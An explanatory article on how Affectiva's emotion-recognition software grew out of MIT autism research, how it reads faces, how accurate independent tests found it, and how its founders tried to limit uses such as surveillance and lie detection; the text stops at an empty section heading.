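# Rosalind Picard and Affectiva: selling emotion recognition and limiting its use

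## How did research at MIT lead to the founding of Affectiva?

Affectiva is an American company that sells software for reading facial expressions. The software began as part of an aid for autistic people who have trouble reading other people's faces. Rosalind Picard, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Rana el Kaliouby, a computer scientist in her research group, founded the company in 2009. It sold first to advertisers, who wanted to know how viewers reacted to their commercials, and later to carmakers. The founders say it refused to sell the software for surveillance or lie detection. Picard left in 2013, and the Swedish company Smart Eye bought Affectiva in 2021.

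### Picard and affective computing

Picard trained as an electrical engineer and designed signal-processing chips at Bell Labs before joining the MIT Media Lab in 1991. Her early research there produced mathematical models for searching collections of digital images, according to MIT Media Lab's *Rosalind W. Picard*. She told ACM ByteCast (2024), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, that the more she studied how the brain copes with complicated and unpredictable input, the more she found emotion systems at work, helping people to reason. She had thought of emotion as the thing that makes people irrational, and she expected the word to ruin her career, so she named her subject "affective computing".

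PBS's *Can AI Learn to Understand Emotions?* recounts that Picard first tried to interest male researchers in doing the work instead of her, and that none of them took it up. Journals rejected her early papers, and one reviewer thought an article of hers might suit an in-flight magazine. Her 1997 book *Affective Computing* defined the field as computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotion. The name avoided the word "emotion", and it also turned out to cover more than "emotion" would have. Picard counts interest, motivation, boredom and frustration as affect, and none of these was on the lists that emotion theorists used when she started.

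Picard's first instruments were wearable sensors for heart rate, muscle tension and skin conductance (how well the skin carries electricity), which rises with sweating and so with bodily arousal. She and her students wore the sensors along with some 50 pounds of computing equipment. They also recorded their surroundings, because a person's pulse can quicken from walking faster or because somebody threatening is approaching.

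Emotion recognition is the part of affective computing that infers a person's emotional state from signals such as the face, voice or skin. People often confuse it with face recognition, which identifies a person by comparing their face with stored faces. Emotion recognition can classify a frown without identifying the person. Daily Research News confused the two in *Affectiva Gets Grant for Online Facial Reader* (2011), which described Affectiva as a "facial recognition technology firm". A person's identity can be checked against records, but their feelings cannot. El Kaliouby, Picard and Baron-Cohen (2006) conceded in *Affective Computing and Autism* that no "code-book" links facial expressions to feelings. People show the same emotion in different ways, and some show emotions they do not feel.

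### El Kaliouby's "mind-reading" software

El Kaliouby discovered Picard's book *Affective Computing* before the two met. In 1998, she had just finished a computer science degree at the American University in Cairo and was looking for a thesis topic when her fiancé found the book on Amazon. It took about three months to arrive, including time in Egyptian customs, she told Ferriss in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* (2020). She then went to the University of Cambridge for a doctorate while her husband stayed in Cairo. She spent her days on her laptop and used it to write to him, and she noticed that it conveyed nothing about how she felt.

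El Kaliouby's thesis, *Mind-reading machines* (2005), uses "mind-reading" as psychologists do, to mean the everyday ability to work out other people's mental states from their behaviour. Most earlier programs either picked out single facial movements or sorted faces into six basic emotions: happy, sad, angry, disgusted, afraid and surprised. El Kaliouby thought these emotions were of little use to a computer, since people using computers are more often concentrating than afraid. She chose six other states: agreeing, concentrating, disagreeing, interested, thinking and unsure.

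Her software worked on video in three stages:

1. It tracked points on the face from frame to frame and converted their motion into elementary actions, such as a turn of the head or a pull at the corner of the lips.
2. It searched the sequence of actions for nine larger "displays", among them a nod, a head shake, a smile and an eyebrow raise. For this it used hidden Markov models, a standard statistical tool for recognising patterns that unfold over time.
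3. A separate probabilistic model for each of the six states combined the recent displays and gave a running probability that the person was in that state.

The software labeled a whole clip by averaging each state's probability over the clip and choosing the state with the highest average. It could add a second label if another state also scored well, and el Kaliouby counted the clip as correct if any label matched.

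She tested the software in two ways. The first test used 164 clips of 30 actors from the Mind Reading DVD, a library of acted expressions. According to PBS, its makers had compiled it to teach autistic children to read nonverbal cues. She trained the software on all the clips but one, had it classify the remaining clip, and repeated this for every clip. Its accuracy averaged 77.4% across the six states, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

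In a second, harder test, sixteen people at a computer vision conference in 2004 acted the six states at a demonstration booth, with ordinary room lighting and other visitors moving behind them. None were trained actors, and their faces were new to the software. Its accuracy on the 88 usable clips was 63.5%, but it recognised "thinking" in only 26.7% of cases. El Kaliouby showed the same clips to 18 people, mostly software developers, who got 54.5% right overall; the best scored 63.6%.

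Matching the best of 18 human viewers is a respectable result, but the "right" answer in both tests was the state the person on screen was trying to portray. Some of the conference visitors were poor actors, and for some clips no viewer gave the "right" answer. The 63.5% therefore measures how often the software's answer matched the state people were told to act out, not how well it would read someone who was really bored or unsure. El Kaliouby listed naturally occurring states among the tasks for future work.

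### The aid for autistic people

Picard came to Cambridge, England, to give a talk in 2004, towards the end of el Kaliouby's doctorate, and offered her a research post at MIT. El Kaliouby replied that she had a husband to go back to in Cairo. Picard suggested that she commute, and she did so for three or four years.

Picard and el Kaliouby applied for joint funding to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in the US. Hackford (2020), in *Reading Your Face*, an article for the Computer History Museum, reports that the agency rejected the proposal as "too ambitious", and that Picard persuaded el Kaliouby to build the system anyway, prove it could work and apply again. They still had some public money to build it. *An Exploratory Social-Emotional Prosthetic for Autism Spectrum Disorders*, the paper by el Kaliouby, Teeters and Picard that first described the device,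 credits an NSF grant for exploratory research and a group of Media Lab sponsors. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the large award that followed, $701,449 to MIT for August 2007 to July 2011, for a joint project with the Groden Center, an autism centre in Providence, Rhode Island.

The aid's wearer carried a small camera pointed at whoever they were talking to. In the 2006 prototype, the camera hung at the neck and a computer sat on the belt, according to MIT Technology Review's *Help for Autism* (2006); el Kaliouby has also described a version with cameras mounted on glasses. The computer used an extended form of her Cambridge software to analyze the other person's face and head movements, then sent the wearer a cue, at that time as sound through a wireless earpiece. If the listener looked bored, for instance, the wearer might hear a suggestion to pause or ask a question.

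The case for such a device rested on the way many autistic people already handled conversation. El Kaliouby and colleagues explain in their 2006 article that some reason their way through it, studying what others say and do as one might study a machine, which is slow and tiring. They quote one person who lay awake after conversations, replaying them to find out what had gone wrong. This person planned the next conversation like a strategy game, but then the other player made an unforeseen move. Software that sorted expressions as they happened could do some of this work.

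The same article likens wearable sensors to a hearing aid or a pair of spectacles, because the wearer is in control and can take them off. That comparison suits a sensor on one's own skin better than a camera aimed at somebody else. The autism aid analysed the expressions of people who could not switch it off. This may matter little in a classroom or a family, where people can explain what the camera is for, but it matters more when a business holds the camera.

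How much the aid helped is hard to say. The project with the Groden Center was to include a clinical study comparing it with the best existing therapies. A first step was to find out how well people read faces without help. Teeters, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2008) reported an early attempt in *Novel Wearable Apparatus for Quantifying and Reliably Measuring Social-Emotional Expression Recognition*. They recorded more than 100 natural conversations with wearable cameras, had ten adults label the expressions, and gave a test made from the clearest clips to eight typical people and five autistic people aged 18 to 20. The test scored only the participants, not the software. Some autistic participants scored barely above chance, while others came close to the good scorers in the typical group.

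The main evidence for the device's effect is el Kaliouby's recollection. She told Ferriss that the children improved while they wore it, and remembered a boy who, after six months, lowered the iPad he had been holding between them and looked her in the eye. She gave no figures, and said the team had not got round to testing whether the improvement lasted after the children stopped wearing the device.

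### From a log of uses to a company

The Media Lab gets part of its funding from corporate sponsors, who visit to see what the researchers are making. Picard and el Kaliouby showed them the face-reading software and sweatbands that Picard had developed with sensors for skin conductance. The visitors kept suggesting uses unrelated to autism, asking el Kaliouby whether she had thought of cars, banking, retail, product testing, or testing films and advertisements. She kept a log of these uses, and when it reached 20, she and Picard decided to start a company, according to *Software that detects how you feel*, an episode of the podcast *Should This Exist?* about el Kaliouby's work.

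El Kaliouby first wanted to hire more doctoral students. PBS dates the request for a bigger team to 2008, and el Kaliouby dates it to 2009. In both accounts, Frank Moss, then director of the Media Lab, refused and told her and Picard to form a company, saying the work was no longer research. PBS describes the founders as reluctant. *The Emotional Face of Machine Learning* (Klein, 2017) quotes el Kaliouby later giving a more practical reason for leaving, which was that it is hard to scale up a project inside a university.

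Picard and el Kaliouby founded Affectiva in April 2009. (Hackford gives 2010, but the Affectiva website and most other accounts give 2009.) At about the same time, they met at Picard's kitchen table to decide which uses they would refuse. Picard became chief scientist, and el Kaliouby continued to lead the work on the facial software. They hired an outsider as the first chief executive, and el Kaliouby later took over the post. Picard's research led to the Q Sensor, a wearable device that measured skin conductance, and el Kaliouby's led to Affdex, software that measured facial expressions through an ordinary webcam.

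Picard and el Kaliouby went to Silicon Valley to raise money in the autumn of 2009, and the word "emotion" again became a problem for Picard. They were two women scientists pitching what was essentially an emotion company to investors who were nearly all men, and they did all they could to avoid what el Kaliouby calls the "e word". The name Affectiva was part of that effort. El Kaliouby told Contagious, in *Rana el Kaliouby*, that "affect" meant much the same thing as "emotion" but sounded less feminine.

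Picard and el Kaliouby pitched investors with a live demonstration, in which a camera followed an investor's face and the software displayed the expressions as they changed. It fascinated people, who suggested their own uses for the software, from shops to dating. The demonstration got the founders meetings, but many investors turned them down. According to el Kaliouby, investors disliked the long list of possible uses, even though that range had made a company seem worth starting. She thinks they found the whole proposition too alien, including her, because she wore a hijab at the time.

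Affectiva's first investment came from Peter Wallenberg, of the Swedish investing family, who already knew Picard and had told her to call if she ever needed money. Later investors included the Silicon Valley firm Kleiner Perkins and Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. The head of Horizons had written to the founders unprompted just after they closed a funding round. The advertising group WPP got in touch in 2011 and became an investor and Affectiva's largest customer. Affectiva raised $53 million in total as an independent company.

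Hackford writes that market research and digital advertising, rather than autism, attracted investors and brought in Procter & Gamble as an important early partner. Public funding also shifted toward these uses. In March 2011, Daily Research News reported that the NSF, which had paid for much of the autism research, had granted Affectiva $150,000 for a six-month project to put Affdex online.

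## How did Affectiva's software read faces, who bought it and how accurate was it?

Affectiva marketed Affdex, its webcam software, as "Emotion AI". El Kaliouby's Cambridge program had left out the six basic emotions, but by 2016 Affdex reported all six, plus contempt.

### From a face to an emotion score

Affdex relied on the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of numbered facial movements, or "action units", that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Action unit 4 is a furrowed brow, and action unit 12 is a pull at the corners of the lips, as in a smile. Affdex could code a video as it played, whereas a trained person working by eye can take five or six hours to code a single minute.

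McDuff, Mahmoud and colleagues (2016), in *AFFDEX SDK*, describe four steps:

1. The software finds each face in the picture and draws a box around it.
2. It locates 34 landmarks on the face. If it is not confident enough about them, it ignores that face.
3. It describes the texture of the face by the direction of the edges between light and dark. From this, it gives each facial movement a score from 0 (absent) to 100 (present).
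4. It combines the movement scores into scores for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and contempt, also from 0 to 100. The combinations come from EMFACS, an offshoot of the coding system that lists which movements go with which emotion.

The 2022 version uses neural networks to find faces and score 20 facial movements, as Bishay, Preston and colleagues explain in *AFFDEX 2.0* (2022). It then still uses a fixed formula to calculate each emotion score as a weighted sum of the movement scores. The anger score, for example, goes up with a furrowed brow, lowered lip corners and pressed lips, and down with raised brows or a smile.

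To train and test the neural networks that score movements, Affectiva collected about 55,000 videos of people in more than 90 countries watching advertisements. Trained coders marked the action units they saw in each video, such as a furrowed brow or a raised lip corner, but not what the viewer felt. The software therefore learned to recognize a furrowed brow from human examples, but it took its description of what anger looks like from EMFACS rather than learning it from angry people.

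In 2019, the podcast *Should This Exist?* tried Affectiva's phone app on well-known television clips. In one, an expert was giving a live BBC interview from home when his small daughter danced into the room. He reached back and gently pushed her away, with what the host thought might be a grimace. The app scored his face at 100% joy, which the host took to mean that the girl had delighted him.

Affdex's joy score measures almost the same thing as its smile score. When students imitated happy faces in *A Comparison of the Affectiva iMotions Facial Expression Analysis Software With EMG* (Kulke, Feyerabend and Schacht, 2020), they averaged 67.5 for joy and 69.6 for smiling. A score of 100% joy therefore means only that the software detected a smile with the highest confidence it can report. People also smile when they are embarrassed, as the man may have been when his child interrupted him on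 live television. The podcast did not compare the score with his own account of how he felt.

Another clip showed Steve Harvey, the host of Miss Universe 2015, returning to the stage to admit that he had named the wrong winner. His face scored 46% for fear, then about 20% for anger, and his disgust score jumped to 80% as he looked down at his cue card. Each emotion has its own scale, so the percentages are not shares of a whole, although the podcast described them as the "relative amount" of each emotion. The 80% means that, by the software's estimate, his face was fairly likely to be making the movements that EMFACS assigns to disgust, such as a wrinkled nose. It does not mean that he was very disgusted. He was talking and looking down, which may have changed how his nose and mouth appeared to the camera.

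### Advertisers

Affectiva's first large market was media analytics, measuring how viewers react to advertisements, trailers and programmes. Advertisers had traditionally asked people what they thought of a commercial after it ended. Affdex recorded consenting viewers through their webcams and could also show at which second they smiled. In 2019, Biometric Update's *Researchers say emotion detection based on biometric facial recognition not reliable* put the company's training data at more than 8 million faces from 87 countries. Only a small part of that can have had human labels, because the 2022 version of the software used 55,000 labelled videos. Besides WPP, Affectiva sold to the market research company Kantar, which chose the software again in 2024, according to a press release on Business Wire.

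The best evidence that advertisers benefited from buying the software comes from *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent* (2014), a study by McDuff, el Kaliouby, Picard and a fourth co-author. In the study, 1,223 people in France, Germany, the UK and the US each watched ten advertisements at home and rated how much they liked them. The study used 170 advertisements, with an average of 72 viewers each.

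The software detected no smile, raised eyebrow, look of disgust or other positive or negative expression in 82.8% of the frames in which it found a viewer's face. Almost half the recordings contained no detectable expression at all. Because one person's recording was therefore of little use, the researchers averaged the scores of everyone who watched the same advertisement. This gave them a curve for each expression, showing, for instance, whether smiling increased towards the end.

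They then used the curves to predict whether viewers liked an advertisement more or less than the median. Their measure of accuracy was the "area under the curve" (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen well-liked advertisement above a randomly chosen less-liked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Using faces alone, the model scored 0.78. Adding the product category and the country raised this to 0.84, and at its best setting the model classified 125 of 165 advertisements correctly. The abstract's figure of 0.85 is for the 75 amusing advertisements only. Faces also predicted which advertisements made people more inclined to buy the brand, with an AUC of 0.76.

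This result is useful for choosing between two commercials. But it concerns the average response of about 70 people, so it does not show that the software can detect whether a particular viewer liked what they saw. The viewers were also an unusual group, because fewer than half of the people who started the survey had a working webcam, and only about half of those who did agreed to be recorded.

*Do emotions in advertising drive sales?*, by Kodra, El Kaliouby and McDuff, compared more than 1,000 viewers' facial responses to 140 advertisements with sales data for those advertisements. Affectiva reports that both surveys and facial responses predicted sales, and that adding facial responses to surveys improved the power to tell successful advertisements from unsuccessful ones by 8%. This modest gain makes the software a supplement to surveys.

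Affectiva later used advertisements to add sentimentality and confusion, which are not among the basic emotions. For sentimentality, Bishay and colleagues compared videos of 5,700 viewers watching 15 sentimental advertisements and 15 others, and found 12 combinations of facial movements that distinguished the two groups. The resulting score separated the two kinds of advertisement with an AUC of 0.79, but was much worse at identifying the sentimental moments within an advertisement, with an AUC of 0.60. Here too, the researchers labeled the advertisements rather than each viewer's feelings, so viewers who were unmoved by a sentimental advertisement still counted as part of its audience.

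### Cars

Affectiva launched a product for vehicles, Affectiva Automotive AI, in March 2018. It used cameras and microphones in the cabin to look for drowsiness and distraction in the driver, and for emotions such as joy and anger in the driver and passengers. Early partners included Autoliv, a Swedish supplier of car safety equipment, and Renovo, a Californian company developing software for self-driving vehicles.

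Some parts of monitoring drivers are easier to defend than reading their emotions. AFFDEX 2.0 counts a blink when the score for closed eyes rises above a threshold and falls again within a set time, and it estimates attention from how far the head turns to the left or right. Drivers with their eyes shut cannot see the road, whatever they feel. Detecting anger also requires inferring emotion from facial movement, and with only one driver, the software cannot average results across many people as it can with a crowd of viewers. El Kaliouby told *Should This Exist?* that countries broadly agreed on the need for sensors inside vehicles, and that China was pushing for rules on monitoring drivers and passengers for safety.

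### Independent tests

Researchers could also buy Affdex through iMotions, a company that sells software for laboratory experiments, and several groups tested it. Kulke and colleagues, at the University of Göttingen, asked 20 students to imitate photographs of happy, angry and neutral faces. The students did this once on camera only and once with electrodes on the muscles that pull up the lip corners and draw down the brow. Electrodes measure the muscles' electrical activity directly, so they can be used to check software that analyzes only images of the skin.

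The two methods agreed well, with a correlation of 0.76 for the software's smile and brow scores and 0.79 for its joy and anger scores. But the researchers compared joy with anger by dividing the difference between the two scores by their sum, so an anger score of 9 with no joy counted as fully angry, just as a score of 90 would. The students' average anger score while imitating angry faces was only 8.9 out of 100. Affdex could tell the angry faces from the happy ones, but a user who counted only high scores as anger would have missed most of the angry faces.

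Imitating a photograph produces a much stronger expression than most people normally show. Westermann, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring facial mimicry*, tested fainter ones. They showed 33 adults videos of faces turning joyful or angry and told them not to imitate what they saw. People tend to copy such expressions slightly anyway, and electrodes on the participants' faces detected this after about 0.4 seconds. Affdex detected the smiles about 0.8 seconds later than the electrodes. It missed the frowns altogether, and its anger score stayed at zero. The researchers had painted the electrodes out of the video because they interfered with the software's eyebrow tracking. They took care not to alter the rest of the face, but the edited area included the brow, where Affdex failed to detect movement.

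Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, compared Affdex with seven competitors on 937 short videos. About half the videos showed people acting one of the six basic emotions, and half showed students reacting to film and television clips. Fourteen human observers labelled the same videos. The humans were right 72% of the time and the programs 54% on average. Affdex scored 50%, sixth of the eight. The best program, Emotient's Facet, scored 62%. Choosing among six emotions at random would give about 17%.

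The gap between humans and software is partly due to the test. For the students' spontaneous reactions, the "right" answer was the emotion that the makers of the video collection thought they saw. Human observers may do well because they read faces as other humans do, even where all of them misjudge what the student felt. The test also had only three spontaneous videos of anger, against 196 of happiness. Still, a customer would have found the software a poor substitute for a human viewer. Dupré and colleagues also cite an earlier test on photographs of posed expressions, where Affdex got 73% right and Facet 97%.

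All of these tests used the older Affdex. *Benchmarking Facial Action Coding at Scale* (Bishay, 2026) compared the newer AFFDEX 2.0 with two free programs on 7,805 webcam videos of people watching advertisements. AFFDEX 2.0 had an average AUC of 0.91 over 13 facial movements, against 0.72 for OpenFace 2.0 and 0.68 for LibreFace. Its lead over OpenFace was smaller when the programs had to classify each movement as present or absent, at 0.75 against 0.67 on a measure that gives the two categories equal weight. Bishay helped to develop AFFDEX 2.0 and works for iMotions, and the program had an advantage because the videos were of the same kind as those used to train it. The test covered only movements, so it does not show whether the emotion scores have improved.

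### Chinese smiles and older faces

In the company's early years, important clients in China complained that the software was "rubbish" and did not work on Chinese people. El Kaliouby told *Should This Exist?* that her team looked through the data and noticed a very slight pull of the lip corners, which she described as a polite or social smile rather than a happy one. The training data had no examples of this smile, so the team added some from Asian faces. She said this fixed the problem but gave no figures.

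Bishay and colleagues later published accuracy by group. The table gives the AUC for detecting facial movements, averaged over the movements.

| Group | Older Affdex | AFFDEX 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| African | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| South Asian | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| East Asian | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Caucasian | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Latin | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Aged 18–24 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The older version was clearly worse on African and South Asian faces, and the newer one has closed most of that gap. But it still reads old people's faces much less reliably than young people's, which is a particular concern in a car, where the driver may well be over 65.

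The coders' labels record only facial movements, so more varied training data can help the software detect a slight smile on a Chinese face but not determine what the smile means. El Kaliouby herself said that a pull of the lip corners could express happiness in one person and politeness in another.

### Barrett's objection

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, has made the best-known case against inferring emotions from faces. She and four colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But angry people often don't scowl, and people who scowl are often not angry. They may be concentrating or have a stomach ache. How people express an emotion also varies with culture and situation. Dupré and colleagues cite the review to support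 their view that the evidence for a unique link between emotion and expression is inconclusive.

If Barrett is right, the weak point in Affdex is its last step, inferring emotion from facial action units. Better cameras or more training faces would not fix this, because a program could detect every action unit perfectly and still be wrong about what the person feels. The rules for that step come from EMFACS, which is widely used but, as Westermann and colleagues point out, never went through peer review.

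Barrett has not softened her view as AI has improved. In Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), published in November, she explains why context matters and why machine learning has not settled how to classify emotions. According to the article, a Canon subsidiary in Beijing fitted its office doors in 2020 to open when someone grinned. Such a door can detect a grin reliably, but the grin is poor evidence of an employee's mood because employees have to grin to get in.

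The objection is weaker against advertising research than against other uses. McDuff and colleagues compared viewers' faces with what they said they liked, and the predictions worked on average even though many viewers showed no expression. Advertising research needs only a loose link between smiling and liking across many viewers, while judging whether one driver is angry or one student is bored needs a much tighter link between that person's face and feelings.

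El Kaliouby has conceded much of this. She said on the podcast *Should This Exist?* that turning action unit 12 into a word for a feeling was the harder part, and that the science behind it was "less well understood". Asked about the fear that such software could expose private thoughts, she said it could detect a nod or a smile but that she had "no idea what's going on in your head". Biometric Update reported that in 2019 she compared the industry to a toddler, who understands basic emotions but has a limited grasp of complex ones. The company's marketing has been less careful. A brochure from Affectiva (2024) describes the software as "designed to detect emotions and cognitive states from the face".

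She was also less careful when explaining why computers needed to read faces. On the same podcast she said that 93% of our communication is nonverbal and that a text message loses all of it. She gave no source, but the number almost certainly comes from two experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published with colleagues in 1967. In one, listeners judged a speaker's attitude from single words spoken in different tones. In the other, people heard the word "maybe" in different tones while looking at photographs of faces. Mehrabian combined the results into a formula for how much a speaker seems to like someone: 7% words, 38% tone and 55% face. He later warned that it applied only when people talk about their feelings or attitudes, so it doesn't show that 93% of all communication is nonverbal.

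## Which uses did the founders rule out, and how firm were the limits?

Picard and el Kaliouby refused to sell Affectiva's software for surveillance, security screening or lie detection, and they required customers to get people's consent before reading their faces. Their accounts broadly agree, but most of the detail comes from el Kaliouby.

### Picard on consent

Picard worried about misuse long before she had a company. Her 1997 book has a chapter called "Potential Concerns", and the contents list on the bookselling site TextbookRush shows sections on privacy, lie detection and "Centralized Recognition and Control". Reynolds and Picard's 2004 paper, *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts*, drew attention to a request from DARPA, the US military's research agency, for proposals for a system that would recognise emotional states and detect "criminal intent". The request emphasised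 technologies that work without people's consent or knowledge.

Picard and Carson Reynolds, her co-author and colleague at the MIT Media Lab, argued that whoever designs an emotion sensor builds moral choices into it, such as which emotions it recognises, who sees the results and for what purpose. They said designers should therefore disclose these choices in an "ethical contract", which the user can accept or refuse.

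They tested the idea in an online survey of 64 people. Each person read four scenarios in which a computer detected an emotion, such as joy or anger, and used it to recommend music or news. About half also read a contract that explained who would have access to the data and why. Participants rated their privacy from 1 ("completely invaded") to 7 ("completely respected"). The average was 2.6 without a contract and 3.4 with one.

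The contract helped, but 3.4 is still below the middle of the scale, and the contract made no significant difference to whether people would use the system. The researchers also asked the contract group to imagine a month of use in which the system kept to its terms. Someone agreeing to a real webcam survey has no such assurance. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the reported figures fit a test that treated each person's four answers as coming from four different people.

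By 2019, Picard was most worried about China. In *Rosalind Picard*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, she said that Americans can freely criticise their president, but that in China even a sceptical expression might be dangerous if software could read it. This concern had led her to hold back on some of her own work. Her group had found a way to measure heart rate and breathing from ordinary video, and then worked on a way to jam the measurement with false signals.

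Picard said in the same interview that Affectiva had "worked super hard to turn away money" from people who wanted to read emotions without prior informed consent. She had left the company six years earlier, so she had inside knowledge only of its first four years.

Picard generally prefers less regulation, but she wanted the American rules on lie detectors to cover emotion recognition. The main federal law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, stops most private employers from using lie detectors on staff or job applicants, though it exempts government employers. She also thought emotional data that can predict a person's mental health should have the same protection as medical data.

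Picard was just as firm in 2024, when she told ACM ByteCast that she had been "opposed from day one" to reading people's emotions without their consent. She also said her group had backed away from some research, which she did not specify, because the group had no good way to prevent misuse.

### The $40 million offer

El Kaliouby says she and Picard set the limits while talking at Picard's kitchen table when they founded the company. She told *Should This Exist?* that they could see security and surveillance would pay well but decided to stay out of both.

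By el Kaliouby's account, Affectiva was a couple of months from shutting down in 2011 when the venture arm of an intelligence agency offered to invest about $40 million. The agency wanted the software mainly for surveillance and lie detection, and Affectiva turned down the offer. El Kaliouby told Ferriss that the company had to think hard about the decision because it did not know whether it had an alternative.

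The Associated Press had already reported the refusal in July 2018, in a story that Truthdig ran as *How Much All-Seeing AI Surveillance Is Too Much?* It described the investor as a "CIA-backed venture capital fund" but gave no sum or year and did not mention that Affectiva was short of money. El Kaliouby is the only person quoted about the offer, so the story shows that she was describing it by 2018 but does not independently confirm it. Picard's remark to Fridman is better support because it comes from the other founder, but she was talking about refusals in general. El Kaliouby is the only source for the size of the offer, its date and how close the company was to shutting down.

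An offer of $40 million would have been about five times everything Affectiva had raised by July 2011. The company had raised $2 million in 2010, according to Global Venturing, and in July 2011 it announced another $5.7 million in a round led by Kantar, WPP's market research division, and the Ohio investment firm Myrian Capital. The offer may have included future contracts as well as investment, since el Kaliouby told Ferriss that the company had turned down both "funding and business" from the government. Without a document or a second witness, the figure is best treated as her recollection.

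El Kaliouby says the company then raised less money from investors who shared its aims. Those investors also had plans for the software. WPP and Myrian took seats on the board, and Kantar's chief executive said he would build Affectiva's technology into his company's research services. Affectiva raised another $12 million in 2012. Turning down the agency kept Affectiva out of surveillance but left it more dependent on advertising.

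### How the limits worked

Affectiva limited how its software was used mainly through its licences. Both founders say customers had to agree to use the software only on people who consented. This made the customer responsible for asking for consent. The person in front of the camera had no contract with Affectiva and might never have heard of it.

It was also hard for Affectiva to check what customers did. Smithsonian magazine's *Smile, Frown, Grimace and Grin* (2015) reports that the company launched a cloud service in 2015 to which customers could upload videos for analysis, but a video of a face does not show whether the person agreed to the analysis. Customers could also run the software on their own devices. Egypt Innovate reports that Affectiva developed this version because clients feared that people would object to having their pictures sent to an outside server. Keeping the pictures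 on the device protects privacy, but it also prevents Affectiva from seeing whom its customers are filming.

Picard's research group at MIT gives participants more control. Under the MIT Media Lab's *Statement of Policy for Research Experiments*, they can withdraw consent at any time and have their data deleted on request. A university committee must also approve each experiment before it starts. Most businesses that license software have no such committee.

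A consent rule protects people better when they are freer to refuse. Paid survey panellists are the most free, because refusing loses them a small fee at most. Sivek notes that advertising research usually relies on volunteers who agree to have their expressions monitored, and McDuff and colleagues found in their advertising study that many refuse.

A driver in an employer's van may sign a consent form too, but they could lose their job if they refuse. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) warn that the privacy risks of emotion recognition may be especially common in American workplaces, where employers' surveillance already reinforces inequality. Boyd and Andalibi (2023) quote a patent for a system that would help employers lay off underperforming staff and promote those with "a positive attitude towards customers". If the driver has signed the form, Affectiva's rule permits both an alarm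 that wakes them when they are drowsy and a log of their angry moments. The alarm protects the driver and need not keep any record, while the log could end up in a performance review.

Passengers are a harder case, because Affectiva designed its car software to read their emotions as well as the driver's. The car's owner may have accepted the terms when buying it, but a friend or a child in the back seat has not. Taken literally, the licence forbids reading that passenger's face, so the carmaker would have to get every passenger's consent or point the camera only at the driver. Picard told Fridman that sensors that don't touch the body may be "the scariest", because people can't tell when they are on or who is behind them.

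### Consent and the cost of error

The founders usually explained their refusals in terms of consent and values, but lie detection can also harm people when the software is wrong. *A Mental Trespass?* (2021) surveyed 129 people about lie detection by AI and found that they mainly considered consent and accuracy. These are separate concerns, because a suspect could agree to a test and still go to prison over a false result, and a hidden camera would be spying even if it never made a mistake.

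Picard told ACM ByteCast that she used to begin her machine learning course at MIT with the consequences of different kinds of decisions, including wrong ones. A small error in a skin conductance reading does little harm when an autistic child is learning to notice that they are getting upset. A wristband that calls for help during a seizure has to be much more accurate, because a missed seizure could be fatal and nobody wants an alarm every time they move their wrist.

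A hypothetical program that misreads one person in ten, whatever their true state, could still be useful for advertising research but would be useless as a lie detector.

- **Advertising:** 1,000 people watch each of two commercials. 500 enjoy the first and 400 enjoy the second. For the first, the program correctly counts 450 of the people who enjoyed it and wrongly adds 50 who did not, for a total of 500. For the second, it counts 360 and wrongly adds 60, for a total of 420. It has misread 200 people, but it still ranks the commercials correctly.
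- **Lie detection:** 10,000 travellers pass through an airport, and ten of them are lying about something serious. The program flags nine of the ten liars, along with 999 of the 9,990 honest travellers. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are lying.

Reducing the error rate to one in a hundred would still leave about ten honest travellers flagged for every liar. The advertising result depends on the program making errors at the same rate for both commercials. But Affdex was less accurate on older faces, so a commercial aimed at pensioners could get an unfairly low score.

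El Kaliouby presented lie detection as something Affectiva's software could do but the company chose not to do. She told Ferriss that people who lie give themselves away with "microexpressions", such as a brief twitch of the eye or lip, and that Affectiva's technology could "totally" detect these with a high-speed camera. Psychologists who have looked for microexpressions have found that they are rare and that people also show them when they are being sincere, so detecting one does not establish that someone is lying.

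More accurate software would weaken the objection about errors but make the lack of consent more serious. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told *Should This Exist?* that he expected AI to become better than people at reading emotion. He asked what would happen if someone got into trouble for a flash of anger on their face, even though they then recovered and did the right thing.

### Can one company's refusal make a difference?

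Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, said on the same podcast that even if Affectiva refused a use, people would know it was possible, and that would create an opportunity for another business. He compared this to the situation of the early atomic scientists, some of whom came to have misgivings but had little power to "uninvent" what they had made.

El Kaliouby replied that Affectiva had clear licensing terms and that she felt responsible for educating the public about good and bad uses. But she accepted his main point and said, "Joi's right." Affectiva's terms bind only its own customers, and other companies sell similar products. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes a camera system that its maker, Zenus, says works even when people wear masks or sunglasses.

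Refusal can still matter despite Ito's argument, because the next supplier may be slower or less capable. The Associated Press story gives the example of Google, which had decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Robert Work, the former Pentagon official who launched the programme, said that other companies would continue the work, but that losing Google hurt because it was "very, very good at it".

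The founders also had different ideas about where responsibility lies. El Kaliouby said on the podcast that all technology is neutral and that what matters is how people use it. On that view, a licence is a natural place to set limits. Reynolds and Picard had argued in 2004 that designers build moral choices into the technology itself, which gives them more ways to limit it. They can leave out a feature, abandon a line of research or build a jammer, as Picard's group did. A determined competitor could still go ahead, but the designers would not have supplied the finished product.

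### The European ban

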